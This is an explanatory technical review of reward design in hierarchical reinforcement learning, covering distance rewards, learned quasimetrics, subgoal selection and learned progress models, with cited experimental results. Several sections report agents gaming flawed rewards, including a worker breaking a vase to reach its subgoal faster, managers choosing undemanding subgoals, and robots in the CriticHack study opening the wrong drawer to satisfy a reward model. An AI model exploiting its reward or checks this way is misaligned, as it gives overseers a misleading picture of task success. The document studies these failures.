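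In the table for the U-shaped corridor, using the number of steps left as the distance removes both failures. The route is ahead from the first step, whatever the subgoal interval. The simplest way to use this count is to give the worker a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the subgoal, so its total reward is minus the number of steps taken. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a 6 × 8 grid with a solid middle and a corridor one cell wide around the edge.

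The subgoals in that grid are cells exactly 5 away, counting rows plus columns and ignoring the obstacle. Two cells that face each other across the obstacle's narrow side are 5 apart by this count, but walking between them can take up to 11 steps. The worker's reward handles such a subgoal correctly because it applies the same penalty to every step the worker takes until it first arrives. For the same reason, the reward is sparse and doesn't indicate which direction to go.

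To get a reward that is both dense and accurate, the designer needs the step count before the worker has made the journey. Researchers therefore train a network $d(s, g)$ to estimate it from recorded behaviour. Such a distance usually has to be asymmetric. Jumping off a ledge may take one step and getting back up may take ten, or be impossible. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) points out that methods which place states in a space and measure ordinary distances between them give the same number in both directions, which makes them a poor fit for environments with irreversible moves. A quasimetric drops the symmetry but keeps the triangle inequality:

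$$d(s, g) \le d(s, w) + d(w, g)$$

The shortest path to $g$ is never longer than a path that goes through a third state $w$, so the network can combine recorded runs. If one run goes from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in four steps and another goes from (4, 0) to the goal at (0, 2) in six, the goal is at most ten steps from the start, even though no single run covers the whole route.

The inequality can also spread mistakes. If the network wrongly predicts that the robot can step through the wall at one point, it must also shorten every distance for which that false step offers a shortcut. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) raises a more general objection to one recent family of these methods, which fits distances over many steps at once. This approach helps with long journeys, but it assumes more about how values are laid out than simpler methods do, and it can perform poorly when that assumption is wrong.

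"Number of steps" also has several meanings, which can lead to different behaviour. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* uses the fewest steps in which an agent could get from one state to another, however unlikely that path is. Suppose the wall in the U-shaped corridor has a gap that the robot squeezes through once in a thousand attempts. The minimum action distance from the start is now 2 again, the same as the straight-line distance. The route around the wall incurs a total penalty of 33 and standing still incurs 2 per step, so the route scores better only from 17 steps on, which is later than with the straight-line distance.

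A distance based on the expected number of steps would correctly treat the gap as a poor risk, but that number depends on the policy being followed. *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that contrastive learning, a common method that trains a network to tell states that really followed from ones that didn't, recovers the distances of the policy that collected the data, not the shortest ones. If that policy took unnecessary steps in the second arm of the U, the learned distance through that arm will be too long. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (2025) finds a similar limit in methods that learn directly from complete recorded runs, and tries to overcome it by adding constraints such as the triangle inequality.

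All of these need data from the places that determine the route. A network trained only on data from one arm of the corridor cannot learn that the two arms join at x = 4.

### A graph of visited states

G4RL (Graph-Guided subGoal representation Generation) was designed for HIRO-style two-level agents. It keeps the straight-line distance and adds a term based on which states the agent has seen follow one another (Zhang, 2025, *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*).

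During training, the agent builds a graph of the states it visits. A state far enough from all the stored ones becomes a new node, and an edge joins each state to the one before it. The edge weight $A_{uv}$ counts how often the agent has moved between nodes $u$ and $v$. A network $E$ then learns to turn each state into a list of features, so that the dot product of two nodes' features matches their edge weight divided by the largest weight in the graph. The dot product should therefore be near 1 for states that often follow each other and near 0 for states with no edge between them.

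Both levels get this dot product as an extra reward. With $\phi(s)$ for the state in the original coordinates, the worker and the manager receive

$$r_{\text{worker}} = -\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - g_t \rVert^2 + \alpha_l\, E(\phi(s_{t+1}))^\top E(g_t)$$

$$r_{\text{manager}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha_h\, E(\phi(s_t))^\top E(g_t)$$

Zhang tested this in five simulated ant tasks, adding G4RL to HIRO and to three related agents. Results were averaged over 20 runs. G4RL improved success or reward in every comparison, and the agents learned faster. It roughly doubled the running time, mostly because the agent has to compare each new state with the stored nodes.

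Using only the manager's extra term worked better than using only the worker's, and the U-shaped corridor suggests why. The training target is 0 for any two nodes without an edge, whether they are two steps apart or ten. For the subgoal (0, 2), the target is therefore 0 at the start and all along the first arm. The worker's squared distance still rises from 4 at the start to 5 after one step, and the extra term doesn't offset this unless the network happens to generalise helpfully. The same zero helps the manager because it makes a subgoal across the wall less attractive than one the ant can walk straight to. Zhang also credits the manager's term with steering it towards subgoals that the worker can reach. On this reading, G4RL helps mostly by keeping subgoals where straight-line distance is already a fair measure, and less by correcting the measure.

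The graph is undirected, so using it assumes that the agent can undo each move. Two of the test tasks, Ant Push and Ant Fall, break that assumption, because a block pushed into the wrong place may stay there. G4RL still helped in both, but the original G4RL paper, *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025), says that more evidence is needed for irreversible environments and that the method depends on careful tuning of several settings. Zhang and colleagues have since turned to directed graphs for their dense rewards. Directed or not, a graph only covers states that the agent has visited, so it can't show a way round the wall until the agent has gone that way.

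### When the distance is between learned features

A robot that works from camera images has no coordinates to measure between. *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by rewarding the robot for how much of its view the target fills. A common substitute for coordinates is to have a network compress each image into a list of features and measure the distance between two lists. The best recent evidence on such distances comes from world models, networks that predict the features that will follow from a sequence of actions. A planner uses the model to predict the results of many sequences, then carries out the one whose predicted result is nearest to the features of a goal image.

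These results come from planning, and nobody trained a policy with the distance as its reward. The planner also searches only briefly, whereas a worker may optimise its reward over millions of steps. But both maximise the same kind of score, so where the distance ranks actions wrongly, it would probably make a poor reward too.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics*, tested a planner in two rooms joined by a doorway. When the planner ranked imagined results by straight-line distance between features, it reached distant goals in 7.0% of attempts. They then trained a small network to estimate how many time steps separate two states in the same recorded run, and ranked the results by that estimate instead. Success rose to 96.7% with the same world model and search. When they shuffled the time labels before training, it dropped to zero.

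Most of the failure came from giving the wrong features too much weight, and the wall accounted for far less. Even when the goal was in the same room, the planner succeeded only 10% of the time. The features did contain the agent's position, which a linear formula could recover to within about two pixels, but position made up less than 1% of the squared distance and other differences between the images outweighed it. On a second set of goals, where the original distance succeeded 1.7% of the time, Li and colleagues measured straight-line distance using only the part of the features that encodes position. Success rose to 90.8%, compared with 97.5% for the learned step count.

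The learned step count depended heavily on the recordings used to train it. Training only on states no more than 50 steps apart cut success from 97.5% to 36.7%. When the recordings rarely included the doorway, the planner failed every time. Adding doorway examples raised success to 100%, though Li and colleagues checked this on a single trained model. Moving the doorway along the wall did limited harm, but turning the wall to a new orientation made the method fail. Their time labels also assign the same distance in both directions, so they would misjudge a ledge that is easier to drop from than to climb.

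In robot manipulation, distance to the goal misjudges progress more often because the task requires a detour than because a wall blocks the way. A gripper may have to move away from an object to get into position before grasping it. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used a planner that predicts five steps ahead on simulated tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps. The robot succeeded in 30% of attempts when its goal was an image of the finished task, and in 76% when it was given subgoals only five steps ahead.

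Better prediction would not have closed that gap. When the researchers replaced the world model with the simulator itself and used the true distances of the hand and the objects from their targets, success still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five steps ahead to twenty. The learned world model reached 40% at twenty steps. Even an exact distance can therefore be a poor guide to which of several short movements is a good start.

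The near subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same episode, so the 76% is closer to an upper limit than to something a robot could achieve alone. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) generates subgoals without such help. A second, coarser world model plans in longer jumps, and its first predicted state becomes the subgoal for the ordinary planner. This raised a real robot arm's success rate from 0% to 70% at picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere, given only an image of the result. Both levels still rank their plans by distance between features, but the coarse level can plan past the detour and give the fine level a subgoal near enough for that distance to be reliable.

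Generated subgoals can themselves be wrong. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, warn that a strong planner will find "wormholes", transitions that a flawed model predicts but that can't really happen. Their coarse model turns random numbers into states that it predicts are reachable within a set number of steps, and the planner searches over those numbers. They penalise extreme numbers, which random sampling rarely produces, to steer the planner away from wormholes. This makes wormholes less likely but doesn't rule them out, and in the two-armed corridor a single one through the wall would be enough to bring back the original problem.

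### What a perfect distance would leave wrong

If a designer knew the exact number of steps from every state to every goal, a reward based on those distances would guide the robot in the U-shaped corridor round the wall. But if a fall ends the episode, the robot may still receive a smaller total penalty by falling, as in the earlier example without a wall. A fallen robot can never reach the goal, so its exact distance is infinite. The program has to use a finite number instead, and any number below 45, the total penalty for walking the route, makes falling immediately the better choice.

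Contact with objects also limits how much a better distance helps. Li and colleagues tested a robot on pushing a T-shaped block into place. Training on the true positions produced a distance that ranked actions much better than before, but success rose only from 40% to 52.7% on goals 50 steps away, and from 16% to 22% on goals 75 steps away. The robot still had to predict the contact correctly, carry out the push and recover from mistakes.

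Even a perfect distance can misjudge progress if arrival at the goal is poorly defined. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) describes simulated humanoids in a U-shaped maze whose networks rely on Euclidean distance. One ran straight at the wall, vaulted over it, landed in the goal region and fell, which ended the episode. Earlier researchers had presented a similar vault as a new capability. The 2026 paper describes the behaviour as undesirable because the humanoid never learned to walk well enough to stay at the goal, and suggests that a bias towards straight lines may be part of the cause.

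That may be right, but correcting the distance might not be enough. If landing in the goal region counts as reaching it, a vault is probably the quickest route, and an exact step count would favour it too. The designer would have to define the goal as standing in the region, not just being in it, to make the longer route the better choice.

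## Subgoals reached at the task's expense

A worker can do damage on the way to a subgoal even when its distance measure is accurate and the criterion for reaching the subgoal is sensible. HIRO's worker is rewarded only for its distance to the subgoal, so damaging its surroundings doesn't reduce its reward. The damage lowers the manager's reward instead, but the manager doesn't choose the motor commands.

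### A vase on the shortest path

Suppose the manager sets a subgoal five steps ahead and keeps it for ten steps. A vase stands on the straight line to the subgoal, and breaking it costs 3 in task reward. The robot can avoid the vase by taking seven steps. Two steps sideways, along a circle centred on the subgoal, leave the robot five steps away, and five straight steps from there miss the vase. If the reach reward is minus the remaining distance, with no discount, the two routes return

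$$\text{direct: } -(4+3+2+1+0) = -10$$

$$\text{detour: } -(5+5+4+3+2+1+0) = -20$$

After arriving, the robot receives a reward of 0 for each step it waits at the subgoal. The worker's best policy is therefore to break the vase, and a better-trained worker will break it more reliably. This optimum is wrong for the task, even though the worker's reward works exactly as designed.

If the worker's objective also includes the task return, with weight $w$, the direct route is worth $-10 - 3w$ and the detour is still worth $-20$, so the worker takes the detour when $w > 10/3$. FeUdal Networks instead puts a weight $\alpha$ on the reach return, and the worker would then take the detour when $\alpha < 0.3$.

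With the distance reward, no single weight works for every subgoal. At distance $d$, the two sideways steps add $2d$ to the penalty, so $w$ has to be above $2d/3$, which is more than 13 for a subgoal 20 steps away. With a reach reward of −1 per step until arrival, the routes return −5 and −7, and any weight above 2/3 protects the vase, however far away the subgoal is. Much of the incentive to break the vase therefore comes from using a reward that penalises delay more when the subgoal is farther away.

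### What the manager can prevent

The manager can protect the vase without changing the worker's reward. It can first send the robot to where the two sideways steps end, then to the original subgoal. The shortest path on each leg misses the vase, so the worker avoids the vase while pursuing its own reward. The manager can learn to do this because the loss of 3 counts against the subgoal that caused it.

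A fixed subgoal interval makes this protection slow. The robot finishes the first leg in two steps but then waits eight more for its next subgoal, so the trip takes 15 steps instead of 5. If the task reward also deducts more than 0.3 per step, the manager gets more reward by letting the worker break the vase.

The agent could avoid the wait by replacing subgoals early. Klissarov and colleagues describe a rule that makes the agent abandon its current subgoal when the estimated value of continuing falls below the value of choosing again. This never lowers the expected return if the lower-level policies are fixed. If they are still learning, unrestricted interruption can collapse the hierarchy, so that the agent chooses again at every step.

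The goal space in this example contains the robot's position but not the state of the vase. The manager can still prevent the damage because the damage depends on where the robot walks. Now suppose the robot is carrying a full cup, which spills if the robot walks fast. The worker earns more reward by walking fast to any distant subgoal, because it arrives sooner. The manager could slow the robot down with a chain of very close subgoals, but the robot might then lurch from one to the next and spill the cup anyway.

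The manager can choose only among the behaviours its subgoals produce. It can prevent damage if at least one useful subgoal leads the worker to a harmless behaviour. Leaving a variable out of the goal space becomes a serious problem when the harmful behaviour passes through the same positions as the harmless one, but faster.

A designer can add the missing variable, the state of the vase, to the goal space. The manager can then set a subgoal five steps ahead with the vase intact. Suppose that a broken vase adds $k$ to the distance, and that the robot breaks it on its second step. This reduces each of the worker's nine remaining rewards by $k$, so the detour is better when $9k > 10$, or when $k$ is above about 1.1. But the designer has to anticipate the vase, and every added coordinate gives the worker another value to match.

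Nachum, Gu and colleagues studied how much a choice of goal space can cost in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The quantity of interest is the gap between the best task return that any policy could achieve and the best that a manager could achieve through that goal space:

$$\text{loss}(\varphi) = \max_{\pi} J(\pi) - \max_{\pi_m} J(\pi_m, \pi_w^{\varphi})$$

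Here $J$ is the expected task return, $\varphi$ maps states to the goal space, $\pi_m$ is the manager, and $\pi_w^{\varphi}$ is a worker trained to reach subgoals in that space. If extra steps carry no penalty, the loss is 0 for the vase. For the cup, it is 3 if a spill reduces the return by 3 and no subgoal prevents one. The 2018 paper derives upper bounds on this kind of loss and turns them into training objectives for $\varphi$. The method changes the space in which the manager sets subgoals but leaves both levels' rewards unchanged. A small bound guarantees that a good manager exists, but training may not find it.

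### Is Ant Push a real case?

HIRO's Ant Push task has most of the same features. In Nachum and colleagues' layout, the ant starts at (0, 0), a movable block fills the square around (0, 8), and the target is at (0, 19). Subgoals don't specify where the block should be. Pushing the block straight ahead, into the square around (0, 16), cuts off the only way to the target.

Suppose the manager sets the subgoal (−8, 8), which is on the correct route. The ant can walk left and then up, or it can walk up, pushing the block ahead of it, and then left. The paths are mirror images, so the distance to the subgoal is the same at corresponding points. If the block doesn't slow the ant down, both paths earn the same reach return, but the second ruins the task. The manager can avoid this by setting (−8, 0) as the subgoal first.

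This argument rests only on the layout. Nachum and colleagues don't report a worker that ruined the task on its way to a good subgoal. The danger they describe comes from heading straight for the target, and in a two-level agent the manager makes that choice. The manager's distance-based task reward favours it, since walking left to (−8, 0) increases the distance to the target from 19 to 20.6.

Even so, the manager's reward favours the correct route over a whole episode. If that route takes 200 steps at an average distance of 14, and the ant then stays on the target, the task return is −2,800. An ant stuck behind the block is at least 7 units from the target, so its return over 500 steps is at best −3,500. A manager that keeps sending the ant forward is therefore stuck on a strategy with a lower return. HIRO's 92% success rate in 2018 shows that a manager can escape or avoid this.

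Later runs of HIRO did much worse on this task. Liu and Jing's runs never succeeded, and Srivastava and Jerath's succeeded 13.4% of the time after five million steps, half the number of steps used in 2018. None of these success rates shows whether the agent failed because its subgoals were bad or because it reached good subgoals in harmful ways. The vase problem could therefore occur in Ant Push, but the published results don't show that it did.

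### Asking for too much

The manager can also choose subgoals that the worker can't reach, especially early in training, when the worker can hardly reach any. This lowers the task return, but as Kreidieh and colleagues point out, the return doesn't distinguish a bad subgoal from one that the worker is not yet able to reach.

Many agents also need a threshold for how close the worker must get to a subgoal to count as reaching it, especially if the worker is rewarded only on success. Bortkiewicz, Łyskawa and colleagues (2024), in *Subgoal Reachability in Goal Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this threshold affects training. The worker never succeeds if the threshold is too small, so it has nothing to learn from. If the threshold is too large, the worker may learn to reach subgoals too imprecisely for the task.

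Their remedy, Adaptive Subgoal Required Distance (ASRD), sets the threshold from the worker's recent performance. At the end of each subgoal, the algorithm stores how far the worker was from it in every coordinate. It then takes a chosen quantile $q$ of the last 1,000 distances as the new threshold for that coordinate:

$$\epsilon_j = Q_q\left(\{|d_j| : d \in B\}\right)$$

Here $B$ is the set of stored distances and $d_j$ is the distance in coordinate $j$. With $q = 0.25$, the threshold is the distance that a quarter of recent attempts came within. The threshold tightens as the worker improves.

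Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested this on Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), Levy and colleagues' 2017 agent, which uses sparse rewards at every level. In the Drawbridge task, the agent has to get a ship through a drawbridge the moment it opens. The ship can't brake, so the agent must learn to wait. The researchers multiplied the original threshold by factors from 0.25 to 4. With ASRD, this factor affects only the threshold used until the algorithm has stored enough distances. The table gives average success rates (%) over five runs.

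| Threshold rule | × 0.25 | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 97.5 | 60.1 | 10.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| ASRD, q = 0.1 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 92.6 |
| ASRD, q = 0.25 | 66.9 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 65.4 |
| ASRD, q = 0.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

ASRD with the strictest quantile works whatever the starting threshold, but the designer has to choose the quantile, and with $q = 0.5$ the agent nearly always fails. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found no quantile best everywhere, and they suspect that the number of coordinates matters. This is plausible because a subgoal counts as reached only if every coordinate is within its threshold. If the coordinates were independent, then with $q = 0.25$ one attempt in 16 would count as reaching the subgoal with two coordinates, and about one in 1,000 with five.

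At the original thresholds, ASRD improved the results in seven of eight combinations of task and agent. That count uses the best of three quantiles for each combination, which favours ASRD. The exception was HiTS, an agent whose manager also chooses how long each subgoal lasts, in a task with two moving platforms. With ASRD, its worker ended closer to its subgoals and had far fewer large misses, but task success fell from 85.7% to between 61.6% and 75.7%, depending on the quantile.

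That looks like subgoal accuracy improving while task performance gets worse, but the evidence is weak. The success rate's standard deviation between runs was 23 to 41 percentage points, and storing only the last 50 distances raised the success rate to 99.3%. Still, the case shows that a worker's accuracy in reaching subgoals can be a poor guide to whether the agent completes the task.

### Asking for too little

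HAC uses subgoal testing to discourage unreachable subgoals. As Bortkiewicz and colleagues describe it, the worker sometimes tries to reach a subgoal without the random variation it normally uses for exploration. If the worker misses, the manager receives a penalty, and so learns to prefer subgoals that the worker can currently reach.

The manager can also avoid the penalty by asking for very little. Suppose it sets ten subgoals per attempt, the algorithm tests 30% of them, and each failed test costs 0.5. Completing the task earns 1. Early in training, the worker misses half of all ambitious subgoals, and the agent completes the task one time in five. The manager's expected returns are

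$$\text{ambitious: } 0.2 - 10 \times 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.55$$

$$\text{stay where you are: } 0$$

Once the worker misses only one ambitious subgoal in ten and the agent completes the task 80% of the time, the ambitious plan is worth 0.65. But a worker that receives only easy subgoals gets no practice at difficult ones and may never become that good, which leaves the manager and worker in a learning trap. A penalty below 0.13 would have prevented this here, but a very small penalty has little effect on the manager's choices.

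Bortkiewicz and colleagues say that agents of this kind often fail because the manager optimises reachability instead of the task return, so its subgoals become easy to reach but don't advance the task. They say that only a narrow range of penalties avoids this in practice. ASRD may help, because a manager that made all its subgoals easier would shrink the stored distances, which would soon tighten the threshold.

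Another way to rule out unreachable subgoals is to limit how far away they can be. HRAC, an agent from 2020, restricts the manager to adjacent subgoals, meaning those the agent can reach within $k$ steps. In the U-shaped corridor with $k = 5$, the manager could set the corner at (4, 0) as a subgoal, since it is four steps away, but not the goal on the other side of the wall, which is ten steps away along the corridor.

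In principle, the restriction need not make the agent perform worse, because the manager can divide a long route into short legs. It also gives the manager no extra incentive to choose the easiest subgoal within the limit. G4RL's bonus for the manager, by contrast, favours nearby subgoals without imposing a limit. But HRAC's restriction corrects only the manager. The subgoal behind the vase is five steps away by the direct route, so it counts as adjacent, and the worker still breaks the vase.

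### The case for predictable subgoals

Srivastava and Jerath argue that a subgoal should also be predictable. In their example, a worker can reach both a narrow doorway and a hallway junction, but it gets through the doorway less reliably. Their method, S3 (Stable Subgoal Selection), gives the manager an incentive to choose the junction.

S3 trains a network to predict where the worker will be at the end of the interval, given its current state and subgoal. The prediction is a weighted mixture of bell curves, so it can represent several distinct outcomes. The total variance of the prediction is

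$$V = \sum_k \omega_k \, \text{tr}(\Sigma_k) + \sum_k \omega_k \lVert \mu_k - \bar\mu \rVert^2$$

Each outcome $k$ has probability $\omega_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the centres. The trace, $\text{tr}$, adds the variances of all coordinates. The first sum measures the spread within each outcome, and the second measures how far apart the outcomes are. If the robot gets through the doorway half the time and otherwise stops four metres short, the second sum is 0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 2² = 4. If it always ends near the same point at the junction, the variance is near zero.

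The manager's potential is $-\beta V$, where $\beta$ is a small weight, and its extra reward is the change in this potential. In the published algorithm, a subgoal with high variance lowers the reward for its own interval and raises the next interval's reward by the same amount. With a constant $\beta$ and a discount of 0.99, 1% of the penalty remains in the manager's return, except for the last subgoal of an episode. This limits how much the manager can gain in the long run by setting undemanding subgoals. Srivastava and Jerath also keep $\beta$ small so that the extra reward doesn't override the task reward.

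Low variance is still an imperfect measure of a good subgoal, because a worker that stands still or walks into the same wall every time also has low variance. The formula measures spread around the average outcome, so a worker that always misses the subgoal in the same way scores as well as one that always reaches it. Srivastava and Jerath mention the average squared distance to the subgoal as an alternative, which would penalise consistent misses but not easy subgoals.

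They added S3 to HRAC and compared the combination with HRAC alone and HIRO. The table gives mean success rates in percent, with standard errors, over five runs of five million steps each.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 5.9 ± 5.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Ant Push | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 18.0 ± 18.0 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.7 | 83.2 ± 3.9 |

The Ant Fall result is good evidence for the bonus. A small error in pushing the block into the chasm can make that task impossible, so predictable subgoals should matter there. They should matter less in Ant Maze, where the three agents perform about equally well. The differences in Ant Push are too small to be conclusive. HRAC's standard error equals its mean, as it would if one of five runs succeeded 90% of the time and the others never did.

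Srivastava and Jerath also checked whether their manager had started to set subgoals that required little of the worker. In Ant Push, they plotted where the worker ended up for a given state and subgoal at three points in training. The end points gradually gathered near the subgoal and moved out of the area from which the ant would push the block the wrong way. They did not cluster around the ant's current position, as they would have if the ant had barely moved. The plots cover a few selected situations, and the agent still failed the task more than 80% of the time.

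### Sharing the worker's return with the manager

Kreidieh and colleagues let the worker's return influence the manager directly. Their method, Cooperative HiErarchical RL (CHER), trains the manager on

$$\eta'_m = \eta_m + \lambda \eta_w$$

where $\eta_m$ is the expected task return, $\eta_w$ is the expected reach return, and $\lambda$ controls how much the manager takes the worker into account. The worker's reward stays the same, so this too corrects the manager.

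An ordinary manager would have to learn by trial and error which subgoals the worker handles well. During training, CHER instead connects the manager's output directly to the subgoal input of the worker's network and calculates how a small change in the subgoal would affect the worker's return. The change can affect the return through the worker's actions and through the distance that the reach reward measures.

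The effect on the measured distance creates an incentive to ask for less. If the robot moves half a unit towards a subgoal four units ahead, it receives −3.5. Had the subgoal been three units ahead, the same movement would have earned −2.5. Over ten steps, asking for one unit less can therefore add 10 to the reach return of a worker that can't get there in time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, that adds 0.1 to the manager's objective. In Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples worth 1 each and avoids bombs worth −1, this is a tenth of an apple. With $\lambda = 1$, it would be ten apples. (The experiments also rescaled the rewards, so the comparison is only rough.)

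CHER did well at low weights. In Ant Gather, it reached a maximum return of 4.10 with $\lambda = 0.01$, compared with 3.04 for the same agent with $\lambda = 0$. In a traffic task where automated vehicles smooth out stop-and-go waves on a motorway, it reached 4,546, compared with 3,852. It also learned the harder goals in Ant Maze several hundred thousand steps sooner, but made little difference for a goal straight ahead. Each result comes from ten runs. A version of HAC that Kreidieh and colleagues adapted to use distance rewards could not solve their Bipedal Soccer task, while CHER learned it in half as many steps as HIRO.

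Kreidieh and colleagues also plotted the reach return and the task return during training in Ant Gather, for several values of $\lambda$. In a Goodhart failure, the reach return would rise while the task return fell. For small $\lambda$, the reach return improved while the task return stayed about the same. For moderate values, the task return rose more slowly at first but ended higher. For large values, learning slowed or stopped, yet the reach return was not much better than at the best setting.

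The reach return and the task return can therefore diverge, but these plots don't show a rising reach return lowering the task return. They also vary how much weight the manager gives the worker, so they don't test what happens when the worker becomes too good at maximising a harmful reward. Nachum and colleagues, and Srivastava and Jerath, compare their agents by task reward or success rate, which can't show whether a failed run had a high reach return.

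CHER has little effect on the vase's safety. The safe route through two subgoals has a reach return of about −11, compared with −10 for the direct route. Weighted by $\lambda = 0.01$, that difference lowers the manager's return by 0.01, while the safe route saves 3 in task reward. But if no subgoal makes the worker behave safely, as with the full cup, changing the manager's objective can't help.

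### Paying the worker for the task

The remaining safeguard makes the worker's reward depend on the task. The simplest version, used in FeUdal Networks, combines the task reward with the reward for reaching the subgoal.

Removing the reach reward can make learning much harder. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of the option-critic architecture, a hierarchy whose lower policies train only on the task reward, and none performed reasonably well on their ant tasks. They suspect that the task reward alone gives the lower policies too little help in learning to walk.

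Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the reach reward with a signal derived from the manager's results. Their method, HiMPo, controls teams of agents, each of which is a worker. In the two-level version, a worker's reward is the manager's advantage divided by the number of steps in the interval. The advantage measures how much better an interval turned out than the manager's value estimate predicted:

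$$A = r + \gamma V(o') - V(o)$$

Here $r$ is the task reward over the interval, and $V(o)$ and $V(o')$ are the estimated values of the manager's observations at the start and end.

Suppose a worker breaks the vase in half of its intervals, so the manager expects to lose 1.5 per interval. If every interval ends in an equally good position, an interval with a broken vase has an advantage of −1.5 and one without has +1.5. Spread over ten steps, this gives the worker −0.15 per step when it breaks the vase and +0.15 when it doesn't. The reward no longer depends on the distance to the subgoal, so the worker has no incentive to break the vase. But every step in the interval earns the same reward, so the worker can't tell from it which action caused the damage.

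Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising this reward also maximises the task return if the other levels stay fixed, the discounts are close to 1 and the interval is not too long. In the experiments, all levels learned at once, so the first condition didn't hold.

In the main test, ten agents gather resources on a grid. An agent can consume a resource for its own reward or deliver it to a fixed place. Delivery extends the episode and may eventually lead to a higher return. The table gives average returns over eight runs for three ways of rewarding the workers.

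| Worker's reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's advantage | 1,467 | 1,221 | 1,168 |
| Manager's advantage plus own task reward | 1,682 | 768 | 381 |
| Own task reward only | 565 | 446 | 375 |

Adding the task reward made the workers much worse at the hard version, probably because each agent receives its task reward for consuming resources, while the benefit of delivering them comes later. In a second task, where robots explore an area together, all three rewards led to similar results.

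These experiments show that adding the task reward directly to a worker's reward can make the worker short-sighted. The manager's advantage is less prone to this because it includes an estimate of future returns, but it depends on the accuracy of that estimate. The experiments don't establish what a single robot would do with a vase in its way, because none of the workers had a distance reward and the conflict was between an agent's immediate reward and a later, larger return.

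A designer who mixes the two rewards also has to choose the weight before knowing how much damage the worker might do. If the penalty for breaking the vase were 0.3 instead of 3, the weight would have to be above 33 to protect it, and the reach reward would then contribute very little to learning. Constrained training methods avoid this choice by setting a limit on the damage instead of penalising it.

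## Learned progress scores in robots and language-model agents

A distance reward needs coordinates in which the goal has a position, and instructions such as "open the middle drawer" or "find the total on this invoice" don't supply them. Designers therefore increasingly replace the measured distance with a progress model, a neural network that estimates how close the agent is to finishing from what it has done so far.

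*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that score a robot's progress towards a goal. Such a model usually takes in camera images (the latest frame, a stretch of video, or a pair from before and after an action) and a goal, given in words or as a picture. It usually outputs one number, which the designer interprets as the share of the task completed or the probability of success. Many models learn from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames are closer to completion.

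A straight-line distance is always measured to the right goal, and its errors are about the route. A progress model also has to infer the goal from the instruction, so it can give a high score for progress towards the wrong goal. In the U-shaped corridor, this would be like correctly counting the steps to the wrong room. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also warn that a reward may improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate progress estimate may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

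None of the trained agents below is hierarchical in the way HIRO is. The robots in *CriticHack* and *Dream2Reward* each follow a single policy. So do the agents trained with MiRA, a method for web agents, and VLLR, a method for robots. These two methods use language models to split tasks into subgoals, but only to help compute rewards during training. The results still matter for hierarchical agents, because a manager that states its subgoals in words needs a way to score its worker.

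### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, trained robots against two published reward models and used the simulator's records to check what the robots did. In their drawer task, the robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out and doesn't complete the task, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure.

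The first reward model, Robometer, takes eight frames of an attempt and estimates the probability that the attempt has succeeded by the last frame. The second, RoboReward-8B, grades an attempt from 1 to 5. A control group trained on true completion, which is available directly from the simulator. Every run started from the same policy, trained on demonstrations, and used the same algorithm for 5,040 attempts. That initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points, over 512 test attempts per policy.

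| Training reward | Task success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Robometer's developers recommend the recipe in the third row. It rewards the robot with Robometer's progress estimate at every step, deducts a fixed penalty per step, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with only 73% of successes, so opening the wrong drawer was the more reliable way to end the step penalties.

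Training on Robometer produced 9.2 percentage points more wrong-object failures than training on true completion, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. The same pattern appeared on a physical robot arm, which ran the simulation-trained policies without further training. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures were 8.3% for the initial policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rates were 10.8%, 17.5% and 20.0%, in the same order. On the real arm, the interval for the difference in wrong-object failures between the two trained policies is wide, from about 4 to 25 points, but it excludes zero.

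Task success on the drawer rose under every one of these rewards, so this isn't the classical Goodhart failure, in which task success rises and then falls. It wouldn't count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition either, since the trained policy succeeds more often than the one it started from. An engineer who tracked only the success rate would see an improvement.

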